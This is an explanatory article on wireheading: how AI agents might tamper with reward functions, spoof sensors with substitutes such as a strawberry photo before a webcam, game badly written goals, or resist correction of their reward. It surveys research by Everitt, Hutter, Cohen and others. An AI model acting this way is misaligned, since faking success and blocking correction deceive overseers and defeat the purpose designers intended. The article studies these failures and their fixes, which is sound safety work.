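# Wireheading and sensory substitutes: whether AI systems learn goals about the world or about their own inputs

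## What it means for an AI to settle for a sensory substitute

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means that a system raises its own reward signal directly instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. In a closely related failure, the system leaves the reward signal alone and manipulates what its sensors detect. Suppose a machine is meant to produce a strawberry and checks its success through a camera. A good enough photograph gives the camera the same image as the fruit, so the machine could hold up the photograph and stop there. The photograph is a sensory substitute, something that produces the same sensor readings as the intended outcome without being that outcome. Both failures can occur because the designers care about something in the world, the machine gets only signals about it, and a machine that can act on the world can often act on those signals too.

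AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, compares wireheading to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter. This could be harmless, since an AI with its counter at the maximum might stop doing anything. The worry is that a powerful AI might take steps to keep people away from the counter. The website's article also notes that some researchers think AI systems are unlikely to wirehead at all.

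The term "wireheading" goes back to the experiments of James Olds and Peter Milner (1954), who put an electrode into a rat's brain to stimulate "reward" directly, as Majha, Sarkar and Zagami recount in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). Science fiction, especially Larry Niven's, popularized "wirehead" as a name for a person addicted to such a current, and AI researchers now apply the term to machines. The unrelated neuroscience term "sensory substitution" means conveying the information of one sense through another, for instance by turning camera images into patterns of touch.

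### Agents, rewards and hidden states

Most of the argument about substitutes uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), a class of methods that use rewards to train a system to make sequences of decisions. The system, called the agent, takes an action in its environment, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Training changes the agent to increase the total reward it receives over time.

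The latent state is the actual condition of the world, which the agent infers from its observations but never sees directly. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses separate symbols for the hidden world state *w*, the observation *o* that derives from it, and the agent's internal state *z*, which the agent updates after each observation and uses to choose its next action. Murphy adds that people often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the hidden state, so that *o* and *w* are the same thing. This assumption removes the problem of sensory substitutes, because a strawberry and a photograph of one could then never look the same to the agent.

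In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out that most RL systems treat reward as something the agent experiences directly. Real tasks, however, usually require the agent to bring the outside world into some state, which it can check only through imperfect perception. They give the example of an office-cleaning robot. If its designers cannot measure cleanliness directly, they may reward the robot for seeing no messes, which it can achieve by closing its eyes.

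Some agents also have a world model, a learned model of how the world works and how their actions change it. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this is useful because an agent can run the model forward to search for good sequences of actions without performing any of them. The part of the agent that does this search, the planner, predicts the results of possible actions, scores them and picks the best. If the world model covers photographs and cameras, the planner can find the photograph trick the first time it would be useful, even if the agent never came across it during training.

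### The strawberry and the picture

The strawberry example comes from *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A teacher wants an AI to learn the concept "strawberry" and shows it objects sorted into strawberries and other things. The AI sees each object as a pattern of pixels from a webcam. The teacher means that something that caused the image is a strawberry, but the AI may learn that the pattern of pixels is itself a strawberry. It could then meet its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

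Suppose an AI works in a greenhouse under a webcam. A classifier, a program that sorts images into kinds, checks the webcam's picture, and the AI gets reward 1 whenever the classifier reports a strawberry and 0 otherwise. The AI can either grow a strawberry in front of the camera or hold a printed picture of a strawberry up to the lens. Growing one succeeds with probability 0.9, and if the plant dies, the classifier reports nothing. The printed picture triggers the report every time but yields no strawberry.

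What the designers meant is the distal goal, a goal about the thing in the world: let *D* be 1 if there is a real strawberry and 0 if there is none. The proximal goal is about the output of the sensing equipment: let *P* be 1 if the classifier reports a strawberry and 0 if it does not. Growing gives an expected value of 0.9 on both scores. The picture gives 0 on *D* and 1 on *P*. So an AI that maximises *D* gardens, and an AI that maximises *P* holds up the picture, for the sake of a tenth of a point. (Yudkowsky's own wording can mislead here. He calls the strawberry a "proximal cause" of the image, because it is near the camera in the chain of causes. Seen from the agent, it is the far end.)

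If there is no picture and no way to make one, both AIs garden. *Environmental goals*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the same situation with an apricot instead of a strawberry. A person watches a plate and presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. As long as the person presses the button exactly when an apricot is on the plate, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to put an apricot there. The designers intended putting an apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to get the button pressed. An agent that can do more has other ways, so the arrangement can work well for a weak agent and fail for a stronger one.

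The channel is the physical route by which information about the goal reaches the learner. In the greenhouse, it runs from the light and the lens through the pixels and the classifier to the memory cell that stores the reward. An agent that needs only that cell to read 1 has many options, because it can interfere at any point along the route. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a channel that includes a person, who looks at a pedestal and presses a button when there seems to be a strawberry on it. A realistic plastic strawberry interferes early, before the signal reaches the person's eyes, so it still has to look like a strawberry. A small robot that runs across the room and presses the button interferes late, so it works regardless of what is on the pedestal or what the person thinks is there.

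### Three failures that go by one name

Writers have used "wireheading" for nearly every kind of interference along this route, and for some failures that involve no interference, so it helps to keep three things separate.

An agent can wirehead in the narrow sense by changing its reward counter. The AI in the greenhouse would do this by writing a 1 into the memory cell, whatever the camera showed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this reward function tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The reward function is the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. It is typically a computer program running on a nearby machine, which an able enough agent could rewrite. In a partly real example from Everitt and colleagues, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and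 a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Amodei and colleagues point out that some sensor or set of transistors has to compute even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, so an agent could in principle tamper with any reward.

An agent can instead spoof its sensors by acting on them or their surroundings so that they report something false. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The reward function is intact and computes the reward correctly from false information. The definition of tampering has to exclude harmless changes to the input, such as a robot turning its head and so changing what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues therefore count it as tampering when the agent pushes the relation between the observation and the task-relevant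 features beyond the range its designers intended. The definition mentions task-relevant features because of cases like the picture of strawberries. A camera with the picture in front of it still works perfectly, but an image of strawberries no longer indicates that strawberries are there.

In the remaining case, the counter and the sensors work correctly, but the agent exploits a badly written goal. Suppose the designers wanted a crop and decided to give a reward of 1 for each new report of a strawberry. The AI grows a single strawberry and keeps carrying it in and out of view. The fruit is real and every report is correct, so the fault is in the reward rule. The standard example is an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot, repeatedly collecting an incidental reward without finishing. Majha and colleagues call this specification gaming. They conjecture that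 every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals is either specification gaming or wireheading, in which they include corrupted observations.

The division between spoofing and gaming is less clean than their conjecture suggests. Everitt and colleagues observe that spoofing is a kind of gaming, since a reward function that a picture can fool is in a sense badly written. They still treat spoofing separately, with good reason, because it needs different repairs. Locking the memory cell does not stop a picture from fooling the webcam, and neither does a better reward rule that counts plants instead of reports, if the count still comes from the same webcam. Majha and colleagues stress that an agent that is physically part of the world it acts on may be able to corrupt its observations or its reward even when the designers have specified the reward function perfectly.

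### Where the boundary blurs

A thought experiment in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows how hard it can be to tell wireheading from a badly specified goal. An AI controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. If it rewrites its internal reward counter, it is plainly wireheading. Armstrong uses the word broadly, so it also counts as wireheading if the AI takes over the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure, or if it threatens the people who decide on the reward. But if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise everywhere, and the barometers measure it correctly. The result would be a disaster for anyone who wanted pleasant weather, but the problem is that the designers specified only air pressure when they wanted something more.

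Another plan falls between these. The AI builds a small dome over each barometer and pumps in extra air. Armstrong also counts this as wireheading, and it resembles putting a picture in front of the webcam. Nobody has touched the barometers, and each one correctly measures the air around it, but that air no longer indicates the state of the planet's atmosphere. Under Armstrong's definition, which aims to capture this, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel so that the channel no longer measures the goal as it was supposed to. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere.

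If the domes around the instruments grow, they eventually merge into a single dome that encloses the Earth, and pumping air into it raises the planet's air pressure. A clear case of fooling the instruments gradually becomes a clear case of doing the task as written, and no particular size of dome marks the change. One reader of the essay objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. That may well be right, in which case real agents would seldom fall between the two clear cases. The definition would still lack a sharp boundary, and Armstrong says it cannot have one.

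Whether an AI is wireheading also depends on how much else there is to do in its world. Armstrong is inclined not to call the circling boat a wireheader, because its game offers little else to do and hitting targets is part of the boat's purpose. The same circling in a rich game like SimCity, where the score is meant to sum up population, taxes and amenities, would look much more like capturing a narrow channel. The designers' aims matter too. The picture in the greenhouse counts as a failure only because somebody wanted fruit, whereas if designers want only a high score, because their AI is competing against another on points, then an AI that seizes the scoring system has done its job.

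The discussion so far concerns what an AI would do if it had one goal or another. Knowing the reward is not enough to tell us its learned objective, meaning what the trained system in fact pursues. The AI in the greenhouse was rewarded for reports of strawberries, and it might have come to pursue strawberries, reports, or something else that happened to go along with both. Another comment on Armstrong's essay gives an example of this third possibility. An AI trained to raise air pressure might end up with the goal of protecting the Earth from cosmic radiation, since thicker air blocks more of it, and might one day enclose the planet in an iron shell. That AI would not care about barometer readings, accurate or faked, but its goal would still not be the intended one. Yudkowsky treats it as an open problem whether an AI trained only through the channel learns the distal goal, the proximal goal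 or neither, and he has sketched a five-part test for an algorithm that gets this right.

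## How an agent's design decides whether fooling its sensors counts as success

Even if designers could write a goal directly into an AI, they would still have to decide what its planner scores when it compares plans. In the greenhouse example, that choice determines whether the AI grows a strawberry or holds a picture of one up to the webcam.

### Four ways to score a plan

To evaluate a plan *a*, the planner runs its world model forward. The model supplies P(*s* | *a*), the probability that the plan leads to the latent state *s*. For each state it also supplies P(*o* | *s*), the probability of the observation *o*, and P(*r* | *s*), the probability of the reward *r*. A standard RL planner scores expected reward, summing over all states and rewards:

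*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) P(*r* | *s*) *r*

Designers can instead supply a utility function *u*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. They can apply it to observations:

*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) P(*o* | *s*) *u*(*o*)

Or they can apply it to the states themselves, as the present world model predicts them:

*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*)

If they are unsure which utility function is right, they can supply several candidates, each with a probability P(*u*), and let the planner average over them:

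*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) P(*u*) *u*(*s*)

The forum essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* labels every utility function with a type that shows whether it applies to environment states, internal states, actions or observations.

For the two plans in the greenhouse, the first three rules give these scores:

| What the planner scores | Growing a strawberry | Holding up the picture |
|---|---|---|
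| Expected reward | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Utility of observations | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Utility of latent states | 0.9 | 0 |

All three planners can have the same world model, and they all predict that the picture will make the classifier report a strawberry. The planner that scores states also predicts that there will be no strawberry, and its score depends only on that prediction. A better world model therefore helps a state-scoring AI grow strawberries, but it also helps a reward-scoring AI find more ways to fool the webcam.

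Suppose the AI is unsure what its designers want, and gives probability *w* to reports and 1 − *w* to strawberries. Growing a strawberry works with probability 0.9 and satisfies both goals when it does, so it scores 0.9 whatever *w* is. Holding up the picture satisfies only the goal of getting reports, so it scores *w*. The AI therefore holds up the picture only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its designers want only reports.

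A utility function could use the AI's whole history, including its actions, and so give no credit for a strawberry image that appears just after the AI has lifted a picture. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed series of steps reliably does the task, designers can always write a reward function that rewards only those steps. In one of their examples, the function rewards an agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. But designers who know the steps could program them directly, so this mainly shows that a reward computed from histories does not have to favour fooling the sensors.

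### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what different kinds of agent would do if they could control their own inputs. They based their agents on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and would need unlimited computing power. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent outputs an action and a small program, and the box runs the program on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can change it to produce any observation.

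The reinforcement-learning agent reads its reward off one part of each observation. It programs the box to replace this part with 1, the highest possible reward, and can leave the rest intact. Ring and Orseau work out how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. They assume that an agent that tries to use the box gets nothing if there is no box, and that an agent that ignores the box gets full reward if there is none and an average reward of *m* if there is one. If *p* is the probability that the box exists, using it is better when *p* exceeds *pm* + (1 − *p*), or equivalently 1/(2 − *m*). This threshold is about 91 per cent for an agent that earns 0.9 by honest gardening, and 50 per cent for one that earns nothing. Since the assumptions favour honest work, a real agent of this kind could switch to the box at a lower probability.

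The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the utility halves with every step it takes to get there. It uses the box because faking those observations can be quicker than reaching the goal. If the box could produce convincing observations in three steps and the real work took ten, the agent would use the box as soon as it assigned a probability above 1/128 to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show it monotonous observations, because the real environment might produce ones it fails to predict.

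Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, apart perhaps from occasional use. It aims to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it learns nothing from inputs that it wrote itself. Its utility also comes from its history of observations, so not every agent of this kind will delude itself. However, a knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't help someone who wants strawberries, because it would garden only as long as gardening taught it something.

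Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", with proofs only where they could give them. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code either stays as it is or turns into that of a "simpleton" agent that always gets a reward of 0. An RL agent that has set its box to give the maximum reward of 1 keeps receiving it for exactly as long as its code survives, so the best such agent behaves like one whose only aim is to survive.

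### Tying the utility to the world model

Bill Hibbard proposed a fix in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent first spends a training period learning a model of its environment, then switches to a utility function that refers to variables in that model. Because the agent cannot observe these variables directly, it infers the probability of each possible value from its past observations and actions, and averages the utility over those values, weighted by probability.

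The idea came partly from introspection. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard writes that he cares about the well-being of his dogs and so will avoid delusions that would keep him from knowing how they are. He judges how they are doing by his mental model of them, which he infers from what he sees. Watching a film does not change this model, because he uses the film to update his model of a make-believe world instead.

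Hibbard tested the proposal on paper in an environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the third. At each step, one variable has a 1 per cent chance of taking an unexpected value, so old observations slowly become useless for guessing. The agent can also overwrite both of its observations with values it chooses, which gives it a simple delusion box. Hibbard proves that it will not do this. Overwriting the observations would make it lose track of the hidden variable without making its guesses right, so its average utility would drift towards the 0.5 it would get from tossing a coin. In a second example, where the utility depends on a variable the agent can observe, it averages 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it permanently blocks its view.

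These results are consistent with Ring and Orseau's, because Hibbard's agent takes its own actions into account and can therefore detect when it has overwritten what it sees. But the proof depends on the agent needing fresh information, and Hibbard notes that this need disappears in a deterministic world. Once the agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can predict everything without looking, so covering its camera would neither help nor hurt it. The proof's guarantee is therefore weaker than it first appears, although the real world is unlikely to be so predictable.

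Hibbard also asks whether the agent might rewrite its utility function into one that delusion would satisfy. He proves that it will not, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement and that nothing else can tamper with its program. This is because the agent judges any proposed rewrite by its current utility function, under which a future self satisfied with fake observations would be a bad outcome.

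All of this requires a good world model. Hibbard accepts this on his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Predicted states and future beliefs

It is easy to confuse Hibbard's proposal with a design that fails. Instead of predicting whether there will be a strawberry, a planner could predict how confident the AI will be, after carrying out the plan, that there is one. The two sound almost the same, and for an ideal reasoner they are the same. As before, *D* is 1 if there is a real strawberry. If the AI remembers what it did and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, then

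Σ P(*o* | *a*) P(*D* = 1 | *o*, *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *a*)

The AI's average future confidence equals its present forecast, so it cannot expect to make itself believe something it now forecasts to be false. If it holds a picture of a strawberry up to the webcam and remembers doing so, it will see a strawberry on the webcam and still believe that there is none.

The equality fails when a plan changes how the AI forms its beliefs. The AI might hold up the picture and delete its memory of doing so, or it might have a perception component that turns images directly into beliefs and ignores the AI's recent actions. Either way, it ends up sure that it has a strawberry. A planner that scores future confidence gives the picture 1.0, so the picture beats the plant again, but a planner that scores states using its present world model gives the picture 0, because this model predicts a greenhouse that contains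 a photograph, no strawberry and an AI with a false belief.

Tomasik (2014) attributes the difference to whether the agent evaluates an action with the beliefs and utility function it has before the action or with those it has afterwards. Suppose an agent could rewrite its code to always report the highest possible value. It would judge the rewrite a complete success afterwards, but a disaster beforehand, because it foresees that it would stop working on anything it now cares about. Tomasik compares this with a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine that would convince you that your family and the whole world are happy. Most people would refuse to enter because they can see beforehand that nobody would be looking after their children, even though they would have no complaints once inside.

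Tomasik concludes that AIs with beliefs about the world should not generally wirehead, but he has doubts and says he has heard of real AIs that did. His argument works best if the agent cannot interfere with how it forms beliefs. But an AI that keeps learning has to change how it forms beliefs, and Tomasik assumes it will check each change using the method it had before that change.

### Learning the goal from evidence

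Nobody knows how to write down a utility function for most real tasks, so it would help if the AI could learn one. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents called value learners, which start with many candidate utility functions and treat their experience as evidence about which is right. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about the proposal, gives the example of a drone delivering you a sandwich. The right destination depends on whether you are at home or at work, so the drone should change its goal when it finds out where you are. A value learner allows for this by scoring each possible future with the probabilities it would give to the candidate utility functions if that future happened.

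This brings back the problem with future beliefs, because an agent that can influence the evidence can influence what it later takes its goal to be. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study this in a setting where the evidence is a reward signal. A person or program with the true utility function looks at the state and sends out an "inner reward". The agent sees only the observed reward, which is the inner reward after a delusion function has been applied to it. This function leaves the reward unchanged when the sensors work properly, but turns every inner reward into 1 if the agent has set its sensor to always report 1.

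In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. One has a probability of 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing, and the other has a probability of 1/3 and assigns +1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can keep the position neutral, or it can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it loses and receives that reward, only the utility function that favours losing will fit the evidence, so the agent will become certain that losing was always the goal. A learner that scores the plan with these later probabilities gives it a value of 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. With its present probabilities, the plan would score 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position's 0. Everitt and Hutter show that a learner without further restrictions values each action exactly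 as an ordinary RL agent does, so learning a utility function does not by itself protect against wireheading.

Using the present probabilities throughout, as in the fourth scoring rule, would work for a single decision. Over many decisions, however, the agent's average utility function changes each time it learns something. An agent that tries to keep its future selves pursuing what it pursues now would then have a reason to avoid learning, or even to remove its ability to learn.

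Everitt and Hutter instead keep the later probabilities and restrict the actions. Their agent can predict either the reward its sensor will report in a state or the reward the candidate utility functions would assign to that state, weighted by their present probabilities. The two predictions agree when the sensor is working. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, it is certain of seeing a 1, but the candidate utility functions do not make a reward of 1 certain. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the value of an action reduces to the state utility averaged with present probabilities, so faking the evidence brings no benefit.

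The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Putting a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door breaks this rule, because you would know in advance what you would see.

A small simulation compared an ordinary RL agent with the restricted agent, using 20 states (five situations combined with four delusion functions) and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose a delusion that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it needs starting probabilities for the utility functions that match the agent's predictions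 about undeluded rewards. In the simulation, two states with sensors known to work were enough to calculate these probabilities, but how to get them for a realistic task remains open. The restriction can also allow a delusion that happens to agree with the candidate utility functions, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in a situation where every candidate gives 0, but the agent has no incentive to seek one out.

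### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues later examined these repairs in a common framework, the causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decisions as squares, chance events as circles and the quantities it maximises as diamonds, with arrows for causal influence. The agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. A diagram can therefore prove that the agent has no such reason, but not that it has one, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

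An ordinary RL agent could gain from tampering with its reward function because its actions can change its future reward function, which affects its future reward. To remove this motive, designers can have the agent score predicted future states with its current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. Changing the reward function then doesn't change the score of a given future.

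A less direct motive may remain, because a different reward function would lead the agent to act differently later. Everitt and colleagues show what follows in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. Two squares let the agent switch its reward settings, and a visit to the user's square corrects them. The agents behave as follows:

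- An ordinary RL agent sets both rewards to positive and collects rocks and diamonds.
- An agent that uses its current reward function, and plans for how changes would affect its later behaviour, stays away from the user and the switches and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current reward function, but plans as though its later selves would go on using it, does not avoid the user or touch the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds.

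So an agent with no wish to wirehead may still resist correction. Designers have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that anticipates corrections without steering them, because it pursues the reward function people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless course of action. The guarantees for all of these designs depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. That assumption can fail if other people can read the reward function, since the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

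Spoofing follows another path through the diagram, from the action to how the sensors work, then to the observation and the reward. For this problem, Everitt and colleagues adopt a version of Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, the internal summary it uses to predict future observations. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can stick fake diamonds or rocks over parts of its view. An ordinary RL agent covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict future observations. A reward function that extracts their positions from the belief state can ignore the fakes.

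This differs from the design that scores future beliefs because the agent works out those beliefs with its current predictive model. The difference matters because a reward function can wrongly score the beliefs of a changed model. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for one would reward the opposite behaviour if used with the other. The fix also works only if the belief state contains the relevant facts. If no future observation could distinguish a fake diamond from a real one, the model could learn to predict observations without representing the difference.

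Everitt and colleagues add that an agent sharing a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the picture clear, because it needs the camera to see. But if the greenhouse webcam feeds only the classifier and the AI navigates with other sensors, the AI could cover the lens without losing any information.

### Errors in the concept

A planner that scores states needs something in its world model that stands for a strawberry. Hibbard notes that designers know some environments completely, such as chess, and can write the utility function directly in terms of the board. They know the physical world only in part, so they have to supply a specification and let the agent match it to something in the model it has learned. His example is a utility of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, where the specification might include a name, an address and photographs. He assumes that some algorithm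 can do the matching but doesn't give details. The match may fail, and it may change as the model grows.

The difficulty is greater when the model is a neural network, whose internal states do not come with labels. Everitt and Hutter count this among the main drawbacks of agents that maximise a utility function over states. Tomasik points out that even telling a human apart from inanimate matter takes many common-sense principles, which someone would have to program or teach. The obvious approach is to train a concept that scores states of the world model for whether they contain a strawberry. The concept might be right about nearly everything the AI has encountered so far but wrong about some unusual objects, such as a lump of dyed wax with the right shape and seeds.

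A planner makes such errors much more important than their frequency suggests. Suppose the concept wrongly accepts one object in a million. An AI that considers ten random objects will almost certainly find none of these errors, but one that considers ten million will find about ten on average. If it can make one of these objects more reliably than it can grow a strawberry, it will, because the object scores close to 1.0 and the plant scores 0.9. A real planner also moves towards whatever scores highest instead of searching at random, and if the concept gives graded scores, some odd object may well score higher than any actual fruit. Researchers have already seen planners exploit errors in learned world models, which is a closely related failure.

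This can happen without any false sensor readings. The AI can predict every detail of the wax lump correctly and leave the webcam alone. Everitt and colleagues allow for this when they warn that an agent may game a belief-based reward function by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets. Their designs remove the motive to tamper but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

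Searching less hard for the best plan would help somewhat. Jessica Taylor has proposed a planner, called a quantilizer, that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of a trusted range of plans. If the average error over that range is at most *c*, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by at most *c*/*f* on average. With an average error of 0.001, picking from the top 1 per cent limits the overestimate to 0.1. Picking from the top 0.01 per cent raises the limit to 10, which is useless when scores run from 0 to 1. The method gives up some performance for safety, and designers still need a range of plans they trust.

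A concept that mistakes wax fruit for strawberries is still mostly about strawberries, but the AI could also learn a concept of the wrong thing altogether. If all its training examples came through the webcam, the concept might cover anything that makes the webcam show a strawberry. A photograph in front of the lens would qualify, and it is a real feature of the latent state because it is part of the greenhouse's actual condition. A planner that scored states with this concept would give the picture 1.0 and the plant 0.9, as the expected-reward planner did. Scoring states therefore moves the problem from planning to learning, where the AI must come to represent the fruit separately from its image and attach its goal to the fruit. Michael Cohen and colleagues have argued that an agent's ordinary experience of reward leaves it unclear which of the two it should pursue.

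## Why ordinary training data cannot separate the goal from its signal

Even an agent that reasons well about its rewards can be unable to learn from them whether its designers wanted an outcome in the world or the signal that reports it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue for this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* with a thought experiment. The designers have a magic box, better than any real measuring tool, that displays a number between 0 and 1 and always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

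Even here, the agent has to work out where its reward comes from. As Cohen explains in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, nobody has a program for the real world to give the agent, so it must build its own world model from experience. One model that fits has the reward equal to the number on the box, and another has it equal to the number the camera captures. Cohen and his co-authors use μ for a world model and call these two μ-dist and μ-prox, for distal and proximal. Other models would fit too, such as one in which the reward equals whatever number travels down a certain wire, but two are enough for the argument.

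In the greenhouse, μ-dist is the hypothesis that the AI gets a reward of 1 when a real strawberry is in front of the webcam, and μ-prox is the hypothesis that it gets 1 when the classifier reports a strawberry. These are beliefs about what produces reward, not goals. But an agent that chooses its actions to get reward will act as if it had the distal goal if it believes μ-dist, and the proximal goal if it believes μ-prox.

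### Why the odds never move

Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two hypotheses after the AI has had a history *h* of actions, observations and rewards:

P(μ-dist | *h*) / P(μ-prox | *h*) = [P(μ-dist) / P(μ-prox)] × [P(*h* | μ-dist) / P(*h* | μ-prox)]

The first bracket holds the AI's prior odds. The second is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the AI's experience. As long as the webcam and classifier work and nobody interferes with them, strawberries and reports of strawberries always occur together. Both hypotheses then give every reward the same probability, so the second bracket equals 1.

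Suppose the AI starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of μ-dist, which makes it about 95 per cent sure. After a million strawberries, the odds are still 20 to 1. The AI learns a great deal about gardening from the extra data, but the odds don't change because both hypotheses make the same predictions about gardening.

Accidents can shift the odds between μ-prox and μ-dist, but only toward μ-prox. If the classifier mistakes a red toy for a strawberry and the AI gets a reward, μ-prox predicts that reward and μ-dist does not. Good engineering makes such accidents rare, which keeps the odds where they started but cannot shift them toward μ-dist.

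Designers could give the AI demonstrations instead of rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what a person does, infers what the person was trying to achieve, and then pursues that goal. Cohen points out in the interview that some machine has to record the person's actions and pass them to the agent. The person may have acted to get good results in the world, but their behavior also reliably put human-like actions into the machine's records. An agent that took this effect to be the purpose would try to control the records. Cohen allows that the agent might initially find this reading less plausible than a reward learner finds μ-prox.

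This uncertainty would matter little if the AI acted only on its present odds. At 20 to 1, holding up the picture has an expected reward of 1/21, or about 0.05, while growing a strawberry has 0.9. The AI would grow the strawberry, and its designers would never learn of the uncertainty.

### Why a far-sighted agent would run a test

The AI can also find out whether the picture works by trying it once. Suppose it has *N* steps left and can either garden or hold up the picture at each step. If the picture works, the AI will keep using it, and if not, it will go back to gardening.

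| Plan | Total reward if μ-dist is true | Total reward if μ-prox is true |
|---|---|---|
| Garden at every step | 0.9*N* | 0.9*N* |
| Try the picture once, then do what works | 0.9(*N* − 1) | *N* |

The test costs 0.9 if μ-dist is true and gains 0.1*N* if μ-prox is true. Weighting these by the odds, the test pays when

0.1*N* × 1/21 > 0.9 × 20/21, or *N* > 20 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 180

With 1,000 steps left, the AI can expect 900 points from gardening and about 3.9 more if it tests. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore test, even though the gain is small.

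The threshold depends heavily on the numbers. At odds of a billion to one, the AI would need nine billion steps to justify the same test. A gardener that never failed would have no reason to test, because the picture could not bring it more reward than the plants do.

When the AI holds up the picture, it gets a reward of 1. If the chance of this happening by fluke under μ-dist was 1 per cent, the odds on μ-dist go from 20 to 1 in favour to 5 to 1 against. A second success makes them 500 to 1 against, and the AI then has little reason to keep gardening. In Cohen's version, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera, and receives the number on the paper.

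The test rules out μ-dist because the channel does send the reward. The designers meant the reward to stand for a strawberry, but only the classifier's output reaches the memory cell, so the agent is right to conclude that μ-prox describes where its rewards come from. Cohen and colleagues can still write in their abstract that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", because the test only shows the agent what causes its rewards. If the agent concludes that the designers were satisfied just by the reward being sent, no later reward can correct it, because every reward arrives through the same channel.

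Critics have objected that an agent that already cared about strawberries would decline the test. Their objection is about how reward affects a learner, and it does not change the Bayesian calculation.

### Yudkowsky's claim about webcams

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the AI safety research institute MIRI, Yudkowsky makes a claim that is easy to confuse with Cohen's. He writes that we know of no function of webcam input that scores highly only in worlds that are safe for people off camera. Whatever images the designers reward, some possible worlds would produce those images while things went terribly wrong off camera. A powerful enough AI that maximised the function could bring about one of those worlds.

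Yudkowsky calls this "a fact about the territory, not the map", meaning that it is true of the environment whatever the AI believes. Cohen's argument is about what an agent would infer from its experience (the map), so it depends on the agent's starting odds, how far ahead it plans and what tests it can run. Yudkowsky's claim about webcams would still be true if the AI in the greenhouse stayed convinced of μ-dist and went on growing strawberries.

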